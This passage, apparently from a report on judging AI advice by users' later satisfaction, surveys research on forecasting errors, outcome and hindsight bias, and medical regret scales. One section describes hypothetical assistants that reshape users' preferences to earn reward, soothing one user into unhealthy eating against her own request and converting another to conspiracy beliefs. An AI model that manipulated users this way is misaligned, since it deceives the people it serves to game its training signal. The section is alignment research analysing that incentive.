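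Slovaronline's *Affective forecasting* includes the abstract of six studies by Gilbert and colleagues, in which participants overestimated how long they would react to events such as a breakup, being denied tenure, and rejection by an employer. If Ruth is typical, she will expect the start-up's collapse to upset her for longer than it would. An assistant that accepts her forecast uncorrected will then favour the hospital too strongly.

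Adaptation also makes later ratings harder to interpret. Suppose two users follow opposite advice. Three years later, one earns much less than the other, but both have got used to their situations and give the same rating. If satisfaction means how people feel, the two pieces of advice turned out about equally well, at least by then. If it means achieving the goals they had when they asked, one user may have lost a great deal that the rating does not reflect.

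*Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002) found that people can want something that makes them less satisfied. Photography students who could change their minds about which prints to keep liked their prints less than students who could not. The chance to change their minds interfered with the mental processes that normally make people content with a choice. Students believed this chance would not affect how much they liked their prints, and most participants in a further study wanted it.

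This effect could make people less satisfied with a decision that careful advice had improved. Suppose Ruth's assistant suggests asking the hospital to keep her post open. If she could return without loss when the firm failed, the average value of leaving in the earlier example would rise from 68 to 80, but she might settle less happily into the new job because she could still go back. A finding about photographic prints is weak evidence about careers, but a researcher who compared only satisfaction scores could rate an assistant lower for protecting its users against bad luck.

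### Decisions that transform the person who makes them

So far Ruth's feelings have changed, but her values could have stayed the same. The philosopher L. A. Paul writes about decisions that change a person's values too. The usual example is having a first child. Paul argues that such an experience can be transformative in two ways. People cannot know what it is like until they have had it, and it may change what they care about.

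The argument that people cannot make such decisions rationally in the ordinary way runs as follows. To compare two options, a person has to judge what each would be worth. The worth of being a parent depends largely on what it is like. People who have never been parents cannot imagine this, so they cannot make the comparison. Even if they could, they would still have to decide whether to use the values they have now or those they would have afterwards.

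Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, replies that pregnancy and parenthood are not beyond imagining in this way, and that even if they were, a woman could still decide rationally by relying on what others say about the value of these experiences. This is a strong reply, since people make many sensible decisions about things they have not tried. Harman also considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are glad that their own children exist. The same objection would apply to a chatbot that summarised parents' accounts, even if it used thousands of them.

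The law professor Cass Sunstein faced a similar problem in judging "nudges", ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any option. He and the economist Richard Thaler proposed that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, distinguishes several cases. Some people already know what they want and the nudge helps them get it, as when an assistant finds a user the cheapest way to repay a loan. Others need help with self-control. But some people would be content whichever way they were steered, or have later preferences that the nudge itself produced. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the criterion gives no unique answer for transformative decisions, because people may be happy with their choice either way. If Ruth's decision about her job is like that, her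 satisfaction after five years cannot show whether "leave" was better advice than "stay".

### Adapting to the options that remain

The social theorist Jon Elster gives a more pessimistic account of later satisfaction. *Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) describes his idea of adaptive preferences, in which people whose options shrink may come to prefer what is left without noticing. Their contentment then looks the same as acceptance of a worse situation. Howard's example is an old circus clown whose father broke his legs in childhood to make him walk comically, and who blessed his father for it. Nobody could tell from his gratitude alone whether he sincerely valued clowning or had learned to value it because his injuries left him little else.

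Ruth's case is milder but raises the same doubt. She might have come to despise hospital work partly because her old department had closed and she could not return to it.

The best answer to this suspicion is that every preference has a cause. Parents make children learn the piano, and adults who are grateful for the lessons are not deluded just because the lessons gave them their taste for music. Howard makes this point against the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined a psychiatrist giving a patient a treatment that replaces one of her beliefs and makes her approve of the treatment. Rawls thought her later approval was irrelevant to whether the psychiatrist acted rightly. Howard agrees if the treatment simply implants the approval, but thinks her approval may count for something if she has developed new values over time and can give independent reasons for them.

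Researchers could therefore ask for reasons as well as a rating. They could also ask Ruth whether she would take her old post back if the hospital reopened it on the same terms. If she likes her present job mainly because the old one is no longer available, her preference might weaken once she could return, though a hypothetical offer is a poor substitute for a real one.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

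People often choose an option because they expect to be satisfied with it later. Harman (2009), in *“I'll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning*, gives the example of a choice between a well-paid job with eighty-hour weeks and a worse-paid one that leaves time for family. Someone who sees that they would be glad to have taken the second job seems to have a good reason to take it. By "glad" Harman means preferring what happened to the alternative, which is not the same as feeling happy.

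The reasoning seems to depend on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if I reasonably believe that I will later have a reasonable preference for something, and that I will be no worse placed to judge it then, I should prefer it now. Harman's main argument against the principle is a counterexample in which a fourteen-year-old is thinking of having a baby. If she has the baby, she will love the child and reasonably be glad that it exists. She will not be misinformed, and she can predict all of this. Yet she should wait, because her life will go much better if she waits. Her later preference is reasonable because she loves a particular child, but there is no such child to love when she is deciding. A preference can therefore be reasonable after a decision even if it would have been unreasonable before.

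Harman still counts expected gladness as a reason to make a choice, since people are usually glad of a choice because it was the better one. But other facts can defeat that reason. For example, the gladness might be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, or come from love for someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. If Ruth had met her husband at the start-up, her gladness at having left would be poor evidence that the assistant advised her well.

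Howard objects that these exceptions rule out too much. Most decisions people want help with affect whom they love and who they become, so expected gladness could guide only small decisions, such as whether to finish a piece of work tonight. Howard thinks the mistake is to consider the attitudes that would follow one option and ignore those that would follow the others. Someone may be glad to have worked on a paper but would have been equally glad to have spent the evening with an old friend, so only a comparison can show whether either was better.

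Randomised trials can compare the satisfaction of people who received different advice, but Harman describes a case in which this comparison misleads. Mary has four children and is only just managing. A fifth would leave all of them considerably worse off. If she has no more children, she will be mildly glad to have been prudent. If she has another, she will love the child and find it unbearable to imagine the child not existing. She would therefore be more intensely glad of the worse choice. Mary's case does not refute Howard's account, which is mainly about what people may permissibly decide for others rather than which option is best for the chooser. But it does count against ranking advice by average gladness, because advice that leads to strong attachments could rank highest even when it leaves people worse off.

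### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, tries to give both earlier and later values a say. A person deciding now decides on behalf of all the selves that make up their life, much as the head of a group decides for its members. Each self puts a value on each possible life, and the person gives each self a weight. The value of a life for the purpose of the decision is the weighted sum:

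Value of a life = Σ (weight of a self) × (value that self gives to the life)

The weights add up to one. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a childless person considering adoption values being childless at 12 and being a parent at 8. After adopting, they would value being a parent at 128 and being childless at 4. If the present self gets three-quarters of the weight and the future self one-quarter, adoption comes to (¾ × 8) + (¼ × 128) = 38. Remaining childless comes to 12, because the person's values would not change. So adoption is the better choice, although the person currently prefers to remain childless.

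In a second example, a person values being a parent at 128 and being childless at 120. After adopting, these values would fall to 12 and 8. The person would prefer being a parent both before and after adopting, but with the same weights, adopting scores 99 and remaining childless scores 120. Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong to steer this person towards adoption. At follow-up, such a parent would truthfully answer yes to "Would you make the same choice again?" A researcher would notice the fall from 128 to 12 only by also asking how much the person values their life and comparing the answer with one from before the decision.

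Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the theory leaves its user to choose how much weight each self gets, and so to make most of the decision. Pettigrew imagines Fernando, who can commit a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that in retirement he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew favours the commitment, partly because it is reasonable to give more weight to selves closer to one's present self. Burri reverses the case with Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will want to give the money to charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits, although it seems at least as reasonable to give more weight to her later, better values.

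Pettigrew argues that people should give every self some weight unless its values are morally abhorrent, and that they may owe more to a self that made sacrifices or will have to live with the result. These limits may be enough to settle the adoption examples. Adopting is the better choice in the first example if the future self gets more than about 3% of the weight, and the worse choice in the second if the future self gets more than about 7%. But the thresholds are this low only because Pettigrew chose examples with such large changes in value. With real people, researchers would need ratings of both options before and after the decision, and some reason to think that a 7 from the earlier self means the same as a 7 from the later one. They would also need the weights, which Pettigrew suggests inferring from what people say and how they have chosen before, though he accepts that many people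 have never settled them.

### Rewarding an AI system for later satisfaction

If an AI system influences what its users want, these puzzles affect how developers should train it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health achieves this better than encouraging good habits. It therefore does so and supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up really satisfied, though her earlier self would be horrified.

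The formal model adds one element to the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning. A person's state of mind at step t, written θ(t), covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change it. Each state of mind comes with its own reward function R, which puts a value on every action. A developer who wants to add up the value of what the system did over H steps must therefore choose whose valuation to use:

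- Real-time reward: Σ R(action at step t, as valued by θ(t))
- Final reward: Σ R(action at step t, as valued by θ(H))
- Initial reward: Σ R(action at step t, as valued by θ(0))

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a user called Bob. The system can either do nothing, which has a reward of zero, or show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. Bob values being shown them at −100 before he believes them and at +100 afterwards. Over three steps, the real-time reward for showing them is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system does best by converting him. Under final reward, converting him scores higher than doing nothing even in a single step, because the action is evaluated using the preferences Bob has afterwards.

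A later rating of AI advice is closest to final reward. The argument for using it is that people understand an episode better once it is over, and Ruth plainly knows more after five years than she did on the day. But in the model, the system can increase this reward either by giving Ruth better advice or by making her easier to satisfy. It might lower her ambitions or persuade her that a bad outcome was a good one, and users can stay satisfied with advice while holding false beliefs. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF already resembles final reward, since raters judge an answer after reading it and the answer can flatter or mislead them. A system with months of contact would have more opportunities to do the same.

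Using the person's original wishes does not solve the problem. If Bob already believes the conspiracy theories when training begins, a system trained to satisfy those wishes is rewarded for keeping him that way, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Such a system can also push people into lives they come to dislike. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. The system would encourage him to become one and to continue even after he finds that he hates it.

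Changing the length of time over which the system collects reward does not solve the problem either. With more time, the system can discover slower ways to influence people and make up for any reward it loses while using them. Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple class of cases, where a change of mind is irreversible, real-time reward always favours influence over a long enough period if the changed person would give higher ratings on average. But a longer period can also expose harm, such as the loss of trust that follows clickbait's early clicks, and YouTube explored longer periods partly for that reason.

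They compare eight objectives and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use. Their most cautious proposal permits only behaviour that the person would judge, in every state of mind they could reach, to be at least as good as having no system. Under this rule, the system might do nothing at all in Bob's case. An adviser to Ruth might also have to keep quiet if she could end up either loving or hating risk.

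The examples are deliberately simple and assume that the developer knows exactly what people value in each state of mind. They prove that these incentives can arise, but they don't show how often real systems would find or act on them. The incentives also depend largely on how the developer uses the later ratings. If a researcher uses them only to assess a finished model, that model has no incentive to influence people. If the developer trains on the ratings, or repeatedly releases whichever version scores best, the incentive or a similar one returns.

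### What developers say they aim for

After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said it aimed to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, but that aim doesn't specify which kind of satisfaction. Alice's assistant would score well on remembered satisfaction or satisfaction with the decision. It would probably also score well on return visits, which OpenAI also treats as a sign of usefulness.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model to behave, has a more demanding aim. It states that Claude should be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world", and that people's reliance on Claude is acceptable if they would endorse it on reflection. Alice's satisfaction would not meet this test unless she also approved of her reliance on the assistant once she understood that it had talked her out of her own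 request.

Endorsement on reflection is much harder to measure than satisfaction. In Pettigrew's account of Thaler and Sunstein's test, the verdict that counts is the one a person would reach with unlimited time, all the relevant evidence and no irrational habits of thought, and researchers cannot interview anyone in that position. People also disagree about what is irrational. Suppose an adviser gets someone to raise their monthly pension contribution from £140 to £200. Whether that person would approve on reflection may depend on whether reflection would remove their strong preference for money now, and economists and philosophers disagree about whether it should. A developer who aims at reflective endorsement has to take a position on such questions, which isn't necessary for counting visits or thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

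If researchers apply the standard only afterwards, it also has the same weakness as final reward, because the assistant may already have changed Alice by the time she reflects. For nudges, Pettigrew proposes asking people both before and after, and asking whether they are glad to have been nudged as well as whether they are glad of their choice. In Ruth's case, a researcher could record on the first day what she wants, how she values both jobs, and what kinds of persuasion she would accept from an assistant. At follow-up, the researcher would show her the transcript and what was known at the time about the company's cash, then ask whether she approves of the advice and of how it influenced her.

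## Experiments on how outcomes distort judgements of past decisions

Ruth would already know that the company had run out of money when she read that transcript, and this could affect her opinion of the advice as much as the advice itself does. Researchers can separate the two effects in experiments by keeping a decision the same and changing only what people learn about its result.

### Outcome bias

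Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result rather than by what could be known when it was made. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. The operation succeeds in one version of the case, and the man dies in another.

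The students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). On average they gave it 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when it failed, although the risk was 8% both times. Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes but had still rated the successes higher.

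Some students may have suspected that the doctor knew more than the case described. Baron and Hershey therefore repeated the test with gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. A man could take either $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, his decision to gamble scored 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Taking the $200 also scored higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3). Ruth might similarly rate the advice to leave more highly once she hears that the hospital has closed her old department, even though nobody had foreseen the closure.

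In their last experiment, the bias favoured the worse decision-maker. Students imagined a classmate choosing which deck to draw a card from for both of them, and each would win $20 if the card was red. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown mix. In two versions, the classmate drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the other deck, winning both times in one version and losing both times in the other. Switching makes more sense after a black card, because it suggests that the mystery deck has few red ones, so the loser had decided better than the winner. But of the 29 students who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the loser, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. A developer who kept whichever assistant had the best results in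 its first few cases could make the same mistake.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. Participants rated the doctor's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. The gap was 0.77 when the patient had made the decision. Unlike the original students, most of these participants thought the outcome should count. Among the 44 who thought it should not, the gap was still 0.64, but with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1.

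The participants in these experiments all judged somebody else's decision. Baron and Hershey suspected that people judge their own decisions in the same way but did not test this. The experiments may therefore be a better guide to how Ruth will judge the assistant than to how she will judge herself.

### Hindsight bias

Outcome bias can occur even when people know the exact odds of each outcome. Usually they don't, and then hindsight bias can distort their judgements further. People with this bias overestimate how predictable a result was once they know it.

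*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports classic experiments in which students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the chances of four possible outcomes without learning which had occurred. Four other groups read the same account, each with a different outcome presented as the true one, and made the same estimates. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 such comparisons, believing that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

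It also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. After the start-up fails, Ruth may similarly feel that the company's cash was the obvious thing to ask about, though on the day it was one of many things she could have asked about.

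Telling people to disregard the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff asked new participants to answer as they would have without knowing the result, their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff describes another study in which participants estimated the chances of events during President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they remembered giving higher chances than they had to events they thought had happened, and lower chances to the others.

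Later research suggests a smaller effect. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, or roughly 0.35 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an effect of 0.39 standard deviations.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations in the experiment where people tried to ignore the outcome. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated that experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled estimate of 0.12. The other failure, a 2024 study by Pinto, reports its result in almost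 the same words, so the two may share data. Hindsight bias is probably real on average, but a researcher can't assume that every user has it, or subtract a standard amount from the ratings.

### Remembering the chosen option as better

Memory can also make a decision look better than it was. Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000), in *Misremembrance of Options Past*, had students choose between two job candidates, two blind dates or two roommates, each with a mixture of good and bad features. Five to 45 minutes later, the students saw the features again, mixed with some new ones, and said which option each had belonged to, if either. They tended to attribute good features to the option they had chosen. Overall, their memories were biased towards the chosen option by 0.22 to 0.44 standard deviations. In the largest experiment, they also attributed good features to their chosen roommate that had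 appeared in neither description.

This is called choice-supportive memory. Ruth might recall that the start-up offered flexible hours when in fact the hospital did, and then rate the advice higher than it deserves. Lind, Visentini and colleagues (2017) reviewed the research in *Choice-Supportive Misremembering* and found solid evidence that people assign features to the wrong option. They found much weaker evidence that people distort facts about the options, invent features, or forget selectively. The longest delay the review specifies is two days, so these studies don't show how large the effect would be after five years.

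People may remember an option too favourably after following advice to take it, just as they do after choosing freely. According to *Remembering chosen and assigned options*, this bias does not occur when somebody else simply assigns the option. But Benney and Henkel (2006), in *The role of free choice in memory for past decisions*, told some participants that their option had been assigned in their best interest, based on their personality profile. These participants and those who had chosen freely remembered their option too favourably, whereas those who believed the assignment was random did not. Users might therefore later rate an assistant's advice more highly than it deserves if the assistant seems to know them well.

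People's beliefs about which option they chose can also affect how they remember the options. In *Memory attributions for choices*, Henkel and Mather falsely reminded some participants that they had chosen an option they had rejected, and those participants' memories then favoured that option. If a follow-up form misstates which job Ruth chose, it could alter her memory of both jobs.

When a decision turns out badly, choice-supportive memory should raise people's rating of it and outcome bias should lower it. How far the two effects offset each other is unknown. Lind and colleagues excluded any study in which people learned something new between choosing and being tested, so they left out studies in which people learned of a bad result during that time.

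### Regret and what other people do

Regret can also vary when the result stays the same. In the consulting experiment by Kornowicz and colleagues, the client was always unhappy. The imaginary consultant had seen either colleagues or a manager usually rely on one source of help, either a senior analyst or AI, and then chose between the two sources. These three factors made eight conditions, with 22 to 36 people in each. Participants answered the Decision Regret Scale, scored here as an average from 1 to 5.

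| What the consultant saw | Regret after using AI | Regret after asking an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues usually ask an analyst | 4.33 | 3.13 |
| Manager usually asks an analyst | 4.30 | 3.28 |
| Colleagues usually use AI | 3.82 | 3.10 |
| Manager usually uses AI | 4.01 | 3.42 |

On average, going against the norm added 0.25 points of regret. Nearly all of this came from people who had used AI. Their regret was about 0.4 points higher where others usually asked an analyst, but people who had asked an analyst reported similar regret whatever others did. Whether the example came from colleagues or a manager made no clear difference.

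Decision justification theory predicts more regret after an unusual choice, which is harder to defend, but it doesn't explain why this applied only to AI. Perhaps people think asking an experienced colleague needs no defence, whatever the norm. When explaining their choice, participants who had asked the analyst were more likely to mention the quality of the help, while those who had used AI were more likely to mention convenience. In earlier experiments by Bogard and Shu, which Kornowicz and colleagues adapted, the norm mattered more than the use of AI, and when algorithms were the norm, people regretted using one less than asking a human. The relative importance of the norm and the use of AI therefore seems to depend on the setting or on how researchers ask about regret.

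If a hospital and a start-up both surveyed staff about the same AI assistant, staff might report more regret at the one where fewer people used AI, because of social norms alone. But the participants only imagined the situation and did not choose the AI themselves. Every client was unhappy, so the experiment also did not test whether norms would matter after a success.

### Blame after advice from a person or an AI

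Onlookers seem to distinguish less between AI and human advisers. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) examined how people judge someone who follows or ignores advice in a decision that affects others. When the person followed advice to be generous, participants gave a human adviser a responsibility score of 37.5 and an AI adviser 35.0. When the person ignored that advice, the human adviser's score was 18.0. Whether the person followed the advice therefore affected the adviser's score far more than whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Participants also punished people who followed a human no less than those who followed an AI.

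The difference between 37.5 and 35.0 is about a tenth of a standard deviation, while the extra regret about AI in the consulting experiment was more than one standard deviation. The consulting experiment measured regret, whereas the other measured how onlookers divided up responsibility, and onlookers do not have to explain a failed report to a manager.

### Outcomes as evidence about advice

A developer might reply that outcomes are still the only hard evidence about advice, because experts can disagree about whether Ruth should have left, but nobody disputes that the company ran out of money.

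Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision if we don't know what the decision-maker knew. Outcomes can also improve our estimate of the odds. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Balls are drawn one at a time and put back, and the first four draws are two red and two blue. If every mix was equally likely at the start, the chance that the fifth ball is blue is 50%. If it is blue, our estimate for the next draw should rise to 57%. In an urn known to be half blue, it would stay at 50%. We can therefore learn something from one result, but usually not much.

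We can learn more from many results. In the earlier example, leaving was worth 68 to Ruth on average, and an assistant that first prompted her to ask about the company's cash raised the average to about 72.7. Suppose researchers compare this careful assistant with one that always recommends leaving, and measure the outcomes for different users in Ruth's position.

| Users of each assistant | Chance that the careless assistant has the better average result |
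|---|---|
| 1 | 28% |
| 100 | about 17% |
| 1,000 | about 0.2% |

When each assistant advises one user, the careful assistant comes out ahead only 35% of the time, and the rest are ties. With 100 users each, the researchers would still rank the two wrongly about one time in six. They would need roughly 900 users per assistant to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. Averaging outcomes reveals the quality of the advice, but only with far more cases than one person will ever have.

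The calculation assumes that one user's luck is independent of another's. Suppose that start-ups succeed 80% of the time in good years and 20% in bad ones, and two years in three are good. The average success rate is still 60%. But in a bad year, people who leave will average 36, compared with 50 for those who stay, and researchers who studied a million of the leavers that year would wrongly conclude that they should have stayed. Researchers therefore need results from many years as well as many people.

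Averaging ratings over a large group reduces the effect of outcome bias, because an assistant whose users succeed more often will also tend to get more of the inflated ratings. But ratings, unlike results, would be biased if people regret using AI simply because it is AI. That regret would affect every user, so it should roughly cancel out in a comparison between two AI assistants, whereas it would count against the AI in a comparison with human advisers, however many people take part.

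### Ways to reduce the distortion

People misremember their forecasts, so researchers can record them before the result is known. On the first day, Ruth could write down how likely she thinks the start-up is to succeed and why she wants to go. The assistant could also give its own estimate. If it gives a thousand people a 60% chance of success and only 400 succeed, its forecasts were probably too optimistic, whatever the users remember. Chat transcripts already preserve the advice.

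A written record corrects memory, but a reader who knows the result may still interpret the record in light of it. Weak evidence suggests that an earlier judgement helps. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, each student rated both the successful and the failed version of a case, and many said they remembered their first rating and repeated it. If Ruth rates the reasoning on the day, she might likewise stick closer to that judgement later. But that judgement might be wrong, so researchers would still want a second opinion.

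Researchers could use outcome-blind rating, in which judges see what Ruth and the assistant knew, and what they could easily have found out, but not what happened next. The main reason to do this is that telling judges to ignore the outcome works poorly, whereas an outcome they never learn can't influence them. The experiments don't show, however, that blind judges are good at recognising sound advice. Ratings given immediately after the advice are also blind to the outcome, and they can reward an answer for being confident or flattering. Blind judges should therefore know something about the subject and have time to check the facts. Researchers would also have to remove later messages from the transcript, because Ruth's requests for help with job applications would reveal the outcome.

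Asking about process and outcome separately, for example "How well did you make this decision?" and "How satisfied are you with how it turned out?", is a simpler remedy, but the outcome can still distort the answers. Baron and Hershey explicitly asked about the quality of thinking, and outcomes still affected the ratings. In a later experiment, they asked people to rate both the decision and the doctor's future competence. People whose first rating depended more on the outcome also tended to let it affect the second, with a correlation of 0.85.

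Prompting people to think about the reasoning first may reduce outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and others in which drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions before the evaluation had this effect. In a follow-up survey, researchers could show Ruth her original reasons and ask about the process before mentioning the result. Because she already knows the result, they could also give the same transcript to judges who don't, and compare their ratings with hers. If hers are much lower only when the start-up has failed, outcome bias is a likely reason, though she may also have learned something about the advice that the judges could not see.

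## Regret questionnaires and long follow-up in health care

Most participants in those experiments gave their judgements immediately and had little at stake. Medical researchers have spent decades asking patients about real decisions, many of them irreversible. They have questioned women up to 14 years after sterilisation, and men an average of more than 16 years after prostate surgery.

### The Decision Regret Scale

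Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues (2003), in *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale*, found no reliable, tested way to measure regret after health care decisions, so they wrote a questionnaire of five statements. The Ottawa Hospital Research Institute now distributes it free of charge and, in *Decision Regret Scale*, describes it as a measure of "distress or remorse" after a health care decision.

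Patients rate each statement from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). Agreeing with the first, third and fifth statements means less regret, while agreeing with the second and fourth means more. Mixing the two kinds of statement guards against bias from people who agree with everything. *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* describes the scoring. The researcher subtracts 1 from each rating and multiplies by 25, so that each rating falls between 0 and 100, then reverses the second and fourth so that 100 always means the most regret. The final score is the average of the five.

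Martin, an invented patient, had his prostate removed a year ago. The cancer has not come back, but he leaks urine, which bothers him.

| Statement | Martin's answer | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | Agree | 2 | 25 |
| I regret the choice that was made | Disagree | 4 | 25 (reversed) |
| I would go for the same choice if I had to do it over again | Neither | 3 | 50 |
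| The choice did me a lot of harm | Agree | 2 | 75 (reversed) |
| The decision was a wise one | Agree | 2 | 25 |

The points add up to 200, so Martin scores 40. If he moved one answer by one step, his score would change by 5.

Brehaut and colleagues tested the scale on men considering treatment for prostate cancer and on three groups of women, who were considering hormone replacement therapy after the menopause, treatment for breast cancer, or additional (adjuvant) treatment for breast cancer. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, was between 0.81 and 0.92. It is close to 1 when people who give a regretful answer to one item tend to do so on the others. Patients with more regret tended to be less satisfied with their decision (correlations of −0.40 to −0.60). Regret was much more weakly correlated with overall quality of life, at about −0.25, which is encouraging because the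 scale is meant to measure regret about a decision rather than how people's lives are going in general.

The scale also correlated with decisional conflict, at 0.31 to 0.52. Decisional conflict is uncertainty about which option to choose, together with its causes, such as feeling uninformed, unsupported or unclear about one's own values. The usual measure is a 16-statement questionnaire, described in OHRI's *Decisional Conflict Scale*. Part of the correlation arises because this questionnaire overlaps in content with the regret scale. It includes the statements "I am satisfied with my decision" and "I expect to stick with my decision", according to EMERGE, an online library of questionnaires. Anyone who disagrees with these will probably score high on regret as well.

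Later studies have found the scale less dependable in some cases. The original validation did not check whether people give the same answers when asked again, according to *Assessing decision regret in caregivers of deceased German people with cancer*. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of the Decision Regret Scale* and found acceptable agreement of 0.71 between the two occasions. But alpha was only 0.40 in *Decision‐Making Readiness and Its Influencing Factors Among Lung Cancer Patients Receiving Chemotherapy*, which suggests that the five items did not all measure the same thing for those patients.

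### Typical scores

Most patients report little regret. *Extent and Predictors of Decision Regret about Health Care Decisions* (Becerra Pérez, Menear and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 59 studies that used the scale after real decisions. The overall mean score was 16.5, and the median of the study means was 14.3. A patient can score 15 by strongly approving of the decision on two items and approving slightly less strongly on the other three.

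Some groups score much higher. *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*, a survey of 1,373 Canadians about their most difficult decision, reports a mean of 28.8 overall and 41.2 among those who had been deciding whether to stop treatment. *Relationships among social support, decision self-efficacy, and decision regret in colorectal chemotherapy* reports a mean of 52.5. Someone who answers "neither" to every item scores 50, so a mean of 52.5 might reflect deep regret among some patients or a general reluctance to agree or disagree.

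Becerra Pérez and colleagues most often found regret linked to decisional conflict, dissatisfaction with the decision, poor physical results and anxiety. Dissatisfaction hardly explains regret, since it is nearly the same thing. The link with poor results is more informative, although outcome bias would produce it even if every patient had decided well.

In *Association of treatment modality, functional outcomes, and baseline characteristics with treatment-related regret*, a study of men with prostate cancer, regret after five years was also strongly associated with how the treatment's effectiveness and side effects compared with the men's expectations. The odds of regret were more than five times as high when either was worse than expected. An adviser who describes the risks honestly should therefore spare people some regret, but so should one who exaggerates them, because patients who expect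 the worst are seldom disappointed. Regret scores alone would not show which kind of adviser a patient had.

### Fourteen years after sterilisation

The best evidence on how regret builds up comes from the US Collaborative Review of Sterilization, which followed women who had their fallopian tubes closed between 1978 and 1987. Of 5,022 women, 2.0% regretted the operation after one year and 2.7% after two, according to *Regret after decision to have a tubal sterilization* (1985).

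*Poststerilization regret* (Hillis and colleagues, 1999) extended the follow-up to 14 years and 11,232 women. By then the estimated chance of having expressed regret at an interview was 20.3% for women sterilised at 30 or younger and 5.9% for those sterilised when older. These figures are cumulative, so a woman who expressed regret in the fifth year still counts in the fourteenth, even if she no longer regrets the decision, and the total can never fall. The one-year and two-year figures count only women who felt regret at that point, which explains part of the apparent rise.

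After Hillis and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics, the younger women were 1.9 times as likely to express regret as the older women, a much smaller gap than in the raw figures. Among the younger women, the likelihood of regret varied greatly with the time since their last child's birth.

| Women sterilised at 30 or younger | Chance of expressing regret within 14 years |
|---|---|
| Within a year of their youngest child's birth | 22.3% |
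| 2–3 years after | 16.2% |
| 4–7 years after | 11.3% |
| 8 or more years after | 8.3% |
| No previous births | 6.3% |

The last row is surprising, because these women had given up the chance of having any children. Perhaps a young woman without children had to be very sure before she asked for the operation, and even surer to persuade a doctor. A new mother in hospital may have agreed to it because it was convenient. The cohort data can't show whether this explains the difference, but they do show that facts known on the day can predict regret many years later. An adviser could have told a 25-year-old with a newborn that women in her position change their minds more often than others.

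Some women changed their minds after events they could not have foreseen. GLOWM's *Sterilization*, a chapter in an online library of women's medicine, lists a new partner and the death of a child as events that often precede regret. It also shows how much the regret rate depends on the question asked. In a 1982 national survey, 26% of sterilised women said they wanted more children, but only 10% wanted to reverse the operation, and either figure could be reported as the regret rate.

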